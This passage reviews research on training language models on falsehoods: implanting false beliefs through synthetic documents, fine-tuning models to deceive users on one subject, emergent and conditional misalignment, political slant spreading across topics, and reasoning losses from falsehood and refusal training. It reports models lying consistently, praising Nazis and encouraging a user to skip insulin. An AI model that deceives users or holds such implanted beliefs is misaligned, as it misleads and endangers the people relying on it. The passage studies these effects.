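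Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found this kind of inconsistency in a real model. They had trained it to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects makes the pull eight times weaker, instead of four times weaker as in the true inverse square law. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the cube law, it correctly identified the law as false.

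### How far a false fact travels

The gravity model was part of a larger experiment by Slocum and colleagues on belief depth, their term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements. The related tasks test for ripple effects, the changes to other conclusions that should follow from changing one fact. Most earlier tests of edited models covered only direct recall and simple logical implications.

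In one case, the false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

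Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. Prompting put a persuasive description of the fact in the model's instructions. Mechanistic editing calculated a change to the weights that store a fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 invented documents supporting the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

| Method | Use of the false fact in related tasks | Behaviour under challenge |
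|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Frequent, but less so for blatant falsehoods | The model often gave up the fact |
| Mechanistic editing | Poor, often limited to one aspect or consequence of the fact | Poor |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Frequent, but less so for blatant falsehoods | The model mostly kept to the fact, unless it was a blatant falsehood |

A false belief can therefore affect a model's conclusions about distant subjects. The belief about gravity even changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the results for mechanistic editing show that a model can also adopt a false claim without most of its consequences, so a falsehood the model asserts doesn't necessarily spread to its other conclusions.

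Plausible facts were much easier to implant. The researchers divided the facts into four groups: events after the model's training data ended, invented versions of recent events, subtle technical errors, and blatant errors such as the gravity law. Blatant errors were the hardest to implant. The probability that the original model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most measures. This is bad news for people worried about official falsehoods, because a claim such as a harvest of 20 million tonnes contradicts nothing in basic science and so should be easier to implant.

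Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes a chain of thought, and told it to look for contradictions in what it knew. Its belief in them did not fall consistently as it reasoned for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). In one example, it noted that the usual advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Careful reasoning does little to correct a false premise that the model treats as something it knows.

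There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to training that rewards acceptable answers. The researchers wanted to make the beliefs as deep as possible. They wrote several paragraphs of background for each fact, partly because a false fact often doesn't settle what else would change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, either the length of the year would change or something else would have to keep it the same. The documents may therefore have taught the model some of the consequences that it later seemed to work out. The judge also skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that clearly favored one version.

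With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the false fact in answering indirect ones. A model trained repeatedly on one official sentence may therefore learn to say it without reasoning from it. Rewarding the official figure in thousands of different conversations about food, trade and prices would be more like training on the varied documents, so the model may be more likely to reason from the figure.

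Slocum and colleagues also trained models on invented conversations in which the assistant supports the falsehood, which is more like how chatbots are trained. Training only on the assistant's replies, as is standard practice, instilled the falsehood less well than training on both sides of the conversation, which worked as well as training on documents.

### Keeping a falsehood within its topic

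Even a deeply implanted falsehood may not affect a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger looked for words such as "false" in the activations of models trained on documents about one false fact. The words rarely appeared for that fact but still appeared often for other false facts, so learning one falsehood had not made the models accept falsehoods in general.

The same kind of training did damage a different ability, that of telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and names they had made up, such as the Ondari River. They scored each model by its average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, although their scores on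 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning held up. The model trained on thousands of facts, each with its own tag, kept most of it.

This loss probably did not come from one false conclusion leading to another, since the temperature for baking cakes implies nothing about the Ondari River. The invented documents may instead have taught the models to treat unfamiliar names as real. An experimenter could check this by training a matched control model on equally artificial documents about a true fact.

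The best evidence that a falsehood can stay within one subject comes from *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), in which Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI and Google to mislead users on one subject while staying accurate on others. The subjects were geography, history, science, music and films, with up to 100 test questions on each.

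| Model | Misleading answers on the target subject | Misleading answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The small numbers in the last column may overstate how far the falsehoods spread. The researchers counted an answer as misleading if it was wrong and the original model had answered correctly. That count would include ordinary mistakes caused by fine-tuning, and only a matched control could separate these from spreading falsehoods. On this evidence, a model that usually gives false answers about history can still be right about science at least 95 percent of the time.

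But trivia is about the easiest test of whether a model can confine an exception to one subject. A question about a river is plainly geography, and a wrong answer to it doesn't affect the release date of a film. The harvest figure affects railways, budgets and public health, so an exception for it would extend into other subjects. The experiment tested recall, not reasoning, so it doesn't show what these models would do with a question like the one about wagons. The researchers also found that models trained on misleading answers to random trivia gave more toxic replies to unrelated prompts, which looks more like emergent misalignment than inference from a false fact.

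It is also unclear how much extra work a model must do to keep an exception. A person who maintains a lie has to concentrate, but a typical language model does about the same amount of computation for each piece of text whether the text is true or false. Most of the extra work is probably in training, because the model needs enough examples to learn where the exception ends. A developer can train the model on plenty of true answers about other subjects, but may never think to include examples about the wagons.

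Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models can maintain a lie, using instructions to deceive consistently rather than fine-tuning. They asked each model a question about trivia, translation or arithmetic, gave it an unrelated task, and then returned to the subject. Some follow-up questions built on the first false answer, so the model had to work out what followed from the lie. GPT-4o lied in about half of its first answers or fewer, but when it lied again, up to 88 percent of the second lies were consistent with the first. Llama 3.3 70B lied almost every time at first. On the follow-up, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro lied in only 7 to 8 percent of cases, and only about half of those lies were consistent. The unrelated task may have made them lose track of the instruction. The lie usually failed because the model went back to the truth, not because the falsehood spread.

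## How training on known falsehoods changes general behaviour

Training a model on a false answer may also change how it answers logically unrelated questions. Someone who lies about the location of the Eiffel Tower, for example, might lie about medicine too. Models learn in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, so training one on answers it treats as false may lead it to answer other questions as a liar, a joker or a fool would.

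### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Betley's group also trained two control models. One learned to write secure code. The other saw the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the misalignment seems to have come from the bad intentions suggested by giving insecure code to someone who doesn't expect it.

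Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in the second control that earlier tests had missed. When they worded the test questions like the training examples, as requests for class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 percent. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

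Conditional misalignment matters here because a developer would normally mix palatable falsehoods with far more ordinary training data. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when the instructions asked for the answer as code. By analogy, a model trained on some false answers about elections might pass a general honesty test and still misbehave when a conversation turned to politics, though these experiments did not include political data.

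### Training on increasingly wrong answers

Insecure code and poisonous recipes can hurt people, so a model trained on them could infer from the harm alone that the speaker is malicious. *Knowingly Wrong* tests whether harmless falsehoods have a similar effect. The researchers took questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on each level in each subject. They trained matched controls on correct answers.

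These examples, which a smaller Qwen model wrote, show what the levels mean.

| Level of wrongness | Where to see the Eiffel Tower | A mathematics problem whose answer is 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | 110 |
| 3 | London | 324 |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 240 |

The ratings cover the whole answer, not only the final number. The level 5 mathematics answer is closer to 108 than the level 3 answer, but its working misstates two of the problem's figures and then ignores one of them.

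The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on two sets of open-ended questions unrelated to the training. The first, from Betley's group, includes questions such as how to make a quick buck. The second came from work at the UK AI Security Institute. For models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent after training on the least wrong answers to more than 60 percent after training on the most wrong. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The correlation was above 0.8 in magnitude on the first set and above 0.7 on the second.

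The models' activations fit the idea that the models had inferred a dishonest speaker. The researchers used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations along these directions when it answered 50 neutral questions. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and they were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

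But the most wrong answers were also the most absurd. Nobody sincerely says that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, so saying it is strong evidence that the speaker is joking or lying. Many people do sincerely say palatable falsehoods. Even when the model is confident that such a claim is false, the claim may be more like the level 1 answers, which had the smallest effect.

### Training on one false fact

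The second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* is closer to political training because it changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that were firmly established in the original model, including the UK's vote to leave the European Union, Germany's legalisation of recreational cannabis in 2024, and facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. They wrote 120 questions for each fact. Some were directly about the fact, while others only depended on it, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris.

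The researchers produced false answers in two ways. In the instructed version, they told the model writing the answers to answer questions about the UK and the EU incorrectly, as if Remain had won the Brexit referendum, and never to admit that this was false. In the immersive version, they described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They deleted both sets of instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained models saw only questions and answers. They trained matched control models on true answers.

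The researchers used a truthfulness probe to measure how much of the true belief survived the training:

Surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

If the result is 2, the probe still scores the true version two standard deviations above the false one. If it is below zero, the probe now scores the false version higher.

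All the models with instructed training asserted the falsehood, but those that retained more of the true belief were more misaligned. The correlation between retained belief and misalignment was 0.96 on the questions from Betley's group and 0.77 on the other set. Immersive training caused less misalignment than instructed training for 11 of the 12 facts. For the fact about mitochondria, the two methods caused equal misalignment on one set of questions. Immersive training also pushed the measure of retained belief below zero in most models.

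The difference between the two kinds of training was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. It almost disappeared for three recent news items, including Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Political falsehoods are often about recent events, so how a developer trains a model on them may matter less than the overall result suggests.

The models became misaligned without losing much knowledge. The researchers ran capability tests on the models for two of the facts, Brexit and the German cannabis law. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within about one point of the original model's. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, were 5 to 8 points below the matched controls' scores. Willingness to help with harmful requests did not change consistently. The model with the false belief was more willing than its control in the Brexit case and less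 willing in the cannabis case.

In the experiment with four subject areas, training on trivia somewhat reduced MMLU scores at some levels of wrongness, and training on cooking somewhat reduced IFEval scores. Misalignment grew as the training data became more wrong, but these losses did not, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misalignment. However, MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and neither test measures how well a model works through a long problem.

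### Does belief conflict cause the misalignment?

The researchers suggest that misalignment comes from the model's internal inconsistency, which is close to what this report calls belief conflict. The 12 facts provide mainly correlational evidence for this. A firmly held fact is harder to overwrite, and denying it is also a more blatant lie. The denial might therefore suggest a dishonest speaker during training, whatever the model treats as true afterwards. In that case, surviving belief and misalignment would rise together without one causing the other.

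The sample is also small. With only 12 facts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. Pluto didn't fit the pattern, because the model trained on it was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The paper first gives the correlation of 0.96 without qualification, but later says that this figure excludes Pluto.

The comparison of instructed and immersive training is better evidence, because it holds the fact constant and changes how the model learns it, but it also changes the wording of the answers. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89 percent of the time. The instructed answers also scored higher on a persona vector for sycophancy for all seven facts that the researchers checked. A model told to give wrong answers may write in a slightly different tone, and the model trained on those answers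 may have learned from that difference. Misalignment rose more slowly with immersive training even when the same amount of true belief survived, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

The probe results also differ between the two experiments. With the 12 facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still clearly separated the truth from the falsehood. In the experiment with four subjects, misalignment rose as the probe became less able to separate truth from falsehood, and only the multiple-choice probabilities stayed higher for the truth. The researchers count both patterns as inconsistency because in each case some measure of belief conflicts with the model's stated answers. This makes their explanation harder to refute, since they can treat a gap between any two measures as support for it.

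Other evidence suggests that a misaligned model sometimes behaves as if it believes its falsehoods, rather than as if it is lying. Sturgeon and colleagues made a Llama model misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. When challenged, the model stood by falsehoods more often than by ordinary true statements, which it defended only 35 percent of the time. These falsehoods were not the claims it had learned in training, so the result doesn't contradict *Knowingly Wrong*, but it suggests that emergent misalignment involves more than belief conflict.

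A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of a model and use invented documents to convince one of them that Remain won. The experimenter would then train both copies on the same false answers. If only the copy that still believed Leave won became misaligned, the wording of the answers couldn't explain the difference. The experimenter could then use the invented documents to convince the misaligned copy that Remain won. If its behaviour improved more than that of an identical misaligned copy given equally artificial documents about something else, this would suggest that a continuing conflict between the model's beliefs and its trained answers sustains the misalignment.

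Several of the 12 facts are political, but the falsehoods are not palatable. Even people who regret Brexit, for example, don't generally want to hear that it never happened. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, and did not test RLHF or models that write a chain of thought. Their results are good evidence that training on harmless falsehoods can misalign a model, but weaker evidence that ordinary training for acceptability does.

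### When believing the falsehood improves behaviour

If belief conflict causes misalignment, a model that fully believes a falsehood may behave better than one that only repeats it. In the harvest example, suppose a developer trains one model on a detailed, consistent story in which the official figure is true, and trains another only to assert that figure. The first might be courteous and try to be honest, but it would sincerely advise the government to export grain that the country needs. The second might still be able to work out that the country is short of grain, but it could be more likely to deceive people about other things.

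The first model would score better on a safety test made up of unrelated questions, even though its advice could cause a famine. A developer who relied on such a test could raise the score by making the model believe the falsehood more deeply. Developers need both alignment tests and accuracy tests, because the model that scores best can differ between them.

The same explanation implies that training a model on a true statement could misalign it if the model treats the statement as false. For example, a developer might train a model to give the correct answer to a question without changing a popular misconception it learned in pretraining. To the model, this would resemble training on a falsehood. *Knowingly Wrong* raises this concern about routine updates to a model's knowledge, but its experiments used false statements, so the concern is untested. The paper recommends checking whether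 a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it.

Screening the training data is unlikely to help. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, flagged at most about 2 percent of the answers in any false-fact dataset, compared with 76 percent in a set of bad medical advice. Persona vectors detected that the data was false but didn't reliably identify which version would misalign the model more.

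### Slanted answers without false statements

A model trained on a palatable falsehood might infer that it is meant to speak as a sincere partisan instead of a liar. For example, a model trained to say that Donald Trump won the 2020 election could adopt his most committed supporters' views on other subjects. A model trained to say that men and women are equally tall could adopt the views of people who play down every difference between the sexes. No experiment covered here tests either case, but there is evidence that models pick up a political identity from much milder data.

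Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 on the same 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers and the other with left-leaning answers. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they passed content moderation. A judging model then scored the political lean of each version's answers on other subjects and compared them with the original model's.

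The right-leaning version moved to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning version moved to the left. The average shifts were 0.19 and 0.17 on the judge's scale. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity and inclusion consultant, produced a leftward shift of 0.15. Multiple-choice tests that needed no judge showed the same pattern, and scores on school mathematics hardly changed. The right-leaning models also tended to choose the right turn at a fork in the road, which suggests that some of the effect is a shallow association between words.

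The fine-tuned models also gave more extreme answers. Graham and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 on two sets of prompts, one meant to draw out hard-right views and the other hard-left views.

| Model | Extremity on hard-right prompts | Extremity on hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

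The right-leaning model scored slightly higher on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones, so part of the change must be that it became more likely to go along with leading questions in either direction. But it also gave extreme answers to 28 percent of open questions such as "What do you think about Black people?", while the original model gave none, so leading questions can't explain the whole change.

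The researchers' food-safety data lets us roughly compare the effects of false statements and a misleading tone. One model learned accurate answers, a second learned the same content in the style of a wellness magazine, and a third learned pseudoscience. The table shows how much more credulous the judge rated their answers on other subjects after training.

| Subject of the questions | Accurate | Accurate, in a wellness style | Pseudoscience |
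|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| History | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.86 |
| Neutral control questions | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Style alone produced a large shift, and false content a much larger one. The judge was probably scoring tone in part, since scores shifted even on neutral questions. A more practical test measured how firmly each model pushed back when a user described a dangerous delusion. The original model scored 0.74, the wellness-style model 0.58 and the pseudoscience model 0.10. When a user said they were skipping insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes, the pseudoscience model encouraged the belief. A developer can evidently make a model less reliable without teaching it anything false, but in this case the falsehoods caused most of the decline.

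Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data reduced the political shifts but did not eliminate them. The left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original model on all ten political subjects tested, while the right-leaning model differed clearly on only two. The effect was also smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that spread a political slant from one topic to another. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small open models on each of six topics, such as immigration and the economy, and compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. Some neurons' activity differed strongly between the two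 versions regardless of topic. When the researchers copied the activity of these general political neurons from a right-leaning version into the original Llama-3.1-8B, its answers moved to the right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

Fine-tuning on one topic changes both general and topic-specific neurons, which helps explain why the slant spreads to other topics. Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons, about 5 percent of the total, during fine-tuning. This reduced the spread by 20 percent on average, so most of it must happen in some other way.

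A model's political answers can change without reflecting an ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite sports teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative. Instead, the two gave similar answers to nine political questions, and both became more supportive of abortion and of the right to bear arms. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Both copies sometimes contradicted themselves when asked to explain their answers.

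An experimenter who trains a model on a political falsehood needs more than one control. Training on true answers about the same topic would show whether the falsehood matters, but only if those answers are as opinionated as the false ones and written in the same style.

### Models trained to deny being conscious

Many chatbots say that they have no consciousness, feelings or preferences. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, argues that developers train them to say this whether or not it is true, and that a model trained to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The argument relies partly on emergent misalignment: if training a model to write insecure code can make it dishonest in general, training it to deny its preferences might too.

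DeTure measured denial in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model first said what creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, then responded to the prompt, and then described what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of first answers and denied having experiences in 18 percent of final ones. Those that denied preferences at the start denied experience at the end in 52 to 63 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the rest.

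This shows that models are fairly consistent about the subject within a conversation, but it doesn't show that denial affects their honesty about other subjects. DeTure acknowledges having no independent way to tell whether any model is conscious and leaves the relevant fine-tuning experiment to future work. A model's choice of writing prompt also isn't strong evidence of a preference, because a model that predicts text will produce some prompt when a user asks for one.

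The claim that training a model to deny being conscious makes it more dishonest in general is therefore a conjecture. Nobody knows whether the denials are false. If they are true, the training teaches the model something accurate, and if the question is open, a flat denial is overconfident but may not be a lie. The explanation in *Knowingly Wrong* implies that the effect would depend on whether the model itself treats the denial as false, which DeTure's conversations can't settle. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to deny being conscious and another to say that the question is unresolved, then compare their honesty about matters that people can check.

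## Reasoning scores after training on falsehoods

A model can become more dishonest or more partisan and still solve mathematics problems as well as before. Few researchers have set out to measure whether training on falsehoods lowers a model's reasoning scores. Most of the available scores come from studies of other questions, where researchers ran a mathematics or knowledge test to check that they hadn't damaged the model's general abilities.

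### What a fair test needs

Fine-tuning can lower a model's reasoning score even when it teaches the model nothing false. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary questions about medicine, everyday situations and mathematics. All three models then did worse on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics word problems. The small Llama model often stopped producing good reasoning steps. Most of the training examples went straight from question to answer, which may have made the models less likely to work step by step.

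A fair test therefore needs a matched control:

Effect of the falsehood = score after training on false answers − score of the matched control

Suppose the original model scores 90 percent, the control 86 and the model trained on falsehoods 85. The last model has lost 5 points, but only 1 of them is due to the falsehoods.

The test problems should be unrelated to the falsehood, since a model that has learned the official but false harvest figure may get problems about grain wrong without reasoning worse in general. In *Knowingly Wrong*, models trained on wrong mathematics answers gave similarly wrong answers to new mathematics questions. They had learned these errors in training, so a low mathematics score would reveal little about their reasoning on other subjects.

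The experimenter also has to ask the model questions that did not appear in training, to check that it learned the falsehood. If the model still gives the true answer, an unchanged reasoning score doesn't show that learning the falsehood leaves reasoning unharmed.

A model's score can also fall without its reasoning getting worse. The model may forget a formula, refuse to answer, or write its answer in a form that the scoring program can't read.

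| | Matched control | Trained on falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong | 90 | 80 |
| No readable answer | 5 | 40 |
| Refused | 5 | 30 |

The model trained on falsehoods scores 5 points lower than the control. But when it gives a readable answer, it is right 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for the control, so unreadable answers and refusals explain the loss. The experimenter should check which problems the model skipped, because refusing the hardest ones would raise its accuracy on the rest. The experimenter can rule out forgetting by including in each problem every fact and formula it requires.

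Benchmarks like GSM8K, whose problems take only a few steps, can miss real damage to a model's reasoning. Suppose training raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 0.5 to 1 percent, and the model never corrects itself. Its success rate falls only from 97.5 to 95.1 percent on five-step problems, but from 61 to 37 percent on hundred-step problems.

### False food-safety advice and mathematics

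Graham and colleagues came closest to a fair test when they tested each of their slanted and pseudoscientific versions of GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. Some of their results follow.

| Training data | GSM8K score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 94.6% | |
| Right-leaning economics | 94.1% | −0.5 |
| Left-leaning economics | 94.5% | −0.1 |
| Right-coded musical taste | 95.5% | +0.9 |
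| Left-coded musical taste | 93.6% | −1.0 |
| Workplace advice with a diversity focus | 94.9% | +0.3 |
| Marketing for food supplements | 95.5% | +0.9 |
| Accurate food safety | 94.2% | −0.4 |
| Accurate food safety in a wellness style | 94.5% | −0.1 |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 78.4% | −16.2 |

The full results cover 20 fine-tuned models. Nineteen scored within one point of the original model and averaged 0.1 points below it, so fine-tuning by itself did almost no harm here. The exception was the pseudoscience model, whose share of wrong answers rose from 5.4 to 21.6 percent.

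Comparing the three food-safety models suggests that false content caused the drop in mathematics scores. All three went through the same training on answers to the same 100 questions. The pseudoscience model scored 15.8 points below the accurate one. If the researchers used all 1,319 problems in the standard test set, chance variation in the problems would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. The wellness-style model scored slightly above the accurate one, so the wellness tone probably did not cause the drop.

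Graham and colleagues link the loss to how far the pseudoscience model's general outlook had shifted. Their other models give some reason to doubt this. On prompts meant to draw out hard-right views, the model trained on right-coded musical taste was about as extreme as the pseudoscience model (0.65 against 0.63), yet its mathematics was fine. The supplement model, trained on selective, persuasive claims that were never false, resisted users' dangerous delusions less than the original model did, but its mathematics was also fine. However, the pseudoscience model changed more overall than either of these models, so the shift in its outlook may have contributed to the loss.

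These results come from one model on one benchmark, apparently with one training run for each dataset, so repeating the pseudoscience run might give a different score. Unlike the accurate answers, the pseudoscientific ones were badly explained as well as false, so the model may have learned to explain badly and then written its mathematical working in the same way. The scores don't show whether it miscalculated, skipped its working or gave answers in the wrong form. Reading a few dozen of its wrong answers would help to show which.

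False food-safety advice is harmful, like the poisonous recipes, so the drop in scores may come partly from the harm and not from the falsehood. We can't use the political models to separate the two effects, because their training answers were slanted but defensible. Their scores are good evidence that training on a political slant in either direction does little to worsen performance in school mathematics, but they don't show what training on political falsehoods would do.

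### Why *Knowingly Wrong* found smaller losses

In *Knowingly Wrong*, the models that learned a false fact about Brexit or German cannabis law lost at most about one point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but became worse at following instructions. Several differences between the studies could explain why the food-safety loss was much larger.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the test. The researchers scored the Brexit models on MMLU by reading off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter on 1,140 questions. The models never wrote out any reasoning, so they could have scored well even if their written reasoning had become much worse. The two studies may therefore not conflict. Testing the Brexit models on GSM8K and the pseudoscience model on MMLU would show whether they do.

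The falsehoods were also different. The claim that Remain won the referendum conflicts with little else a model knows, whereas pseudoscience conflicts with much of chemistry, biology and medicine. Training on pseudoscience also gives the model practice in bad explanation, which could cause the wider damage to rules of reasoning that Yudkowsky describes. *Knowingly Wrong* did train models on wrong answers across whole subjects, but the answers about trivia, cooking and sports were single short sentences with no argument. The wrong mathematics answers did contain bad working, and MMLU scores held up there too, but the test again required no working.

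The training methods may also matter. *Knowingly Wrong* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, whose details are not public.

Following instructions less well could itself lower a model's reasoning score, since many tests require answers in a set format. The falsehoods did not cause all of this decline, because the matched controls also followed instructions less well than the original model.

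### Models trained to be warm

Training models to be friendly is a useful comparison because it rewards acceptable answers without deliberately teaching anything false. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 real chatbot replies that another model had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and factual accuracy. After this training, the models got more questions wrong.

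| Subject of the questions | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worse cases. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when users stated a false belief.

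The warm models still did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two tests would have concluded that making the models warmer did little harm.

The study has good controls. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. Warm replies were shorter and so may have been less careful, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

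Most of these results fit a model that reasons as well as before but gives accuracy less weight when the truth is unwelcome. The medical result fits less well, because the basic version of each question mentioned no feelings or opinion, so there was no obvious flattering answer. Medical exam questions often require working from symptoms to a diagnosis, so some of the loss may be in reasoning.

### Refusal training and the "safety tax"

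To avoid unacceptable answers, a developer can train a model to refuse instead of teaching it falsehoods, but refusal training can severely reduce reasoning scores. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model that writes long chains of thought, on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. In the DirectRefusal version, each refusal followed a short, fixed thought, while in SafeChain each response followed a long chain of thought.

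The tests were AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science) and MATH500 (harder school mathematics). The last column gives the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
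| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning scores by more than its reasoning training had raised them. The drop was much larger than the one from training on pseudoscience, even though DirectRefusal involved no falsehood. The most likely cause is a change of format, since the model was trained on a thousand examples of brief thinking. Huang and colleagues compared each model with its version before safety training, but not with a control trained on equally short thoughts about harmless questions, so they can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of thinking less.

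The loss after SafeChain was smaller and less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point drop is three problems. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. If they are right, some of the loss in reasoning comes from training a model on text unlike its own. But this model also became only slightly safer. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

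*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, which complicates the explanation based on short thoughts. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF can also reduce performance on translation, reading comprehension and general questions, and the available remedies leave a slight loss.

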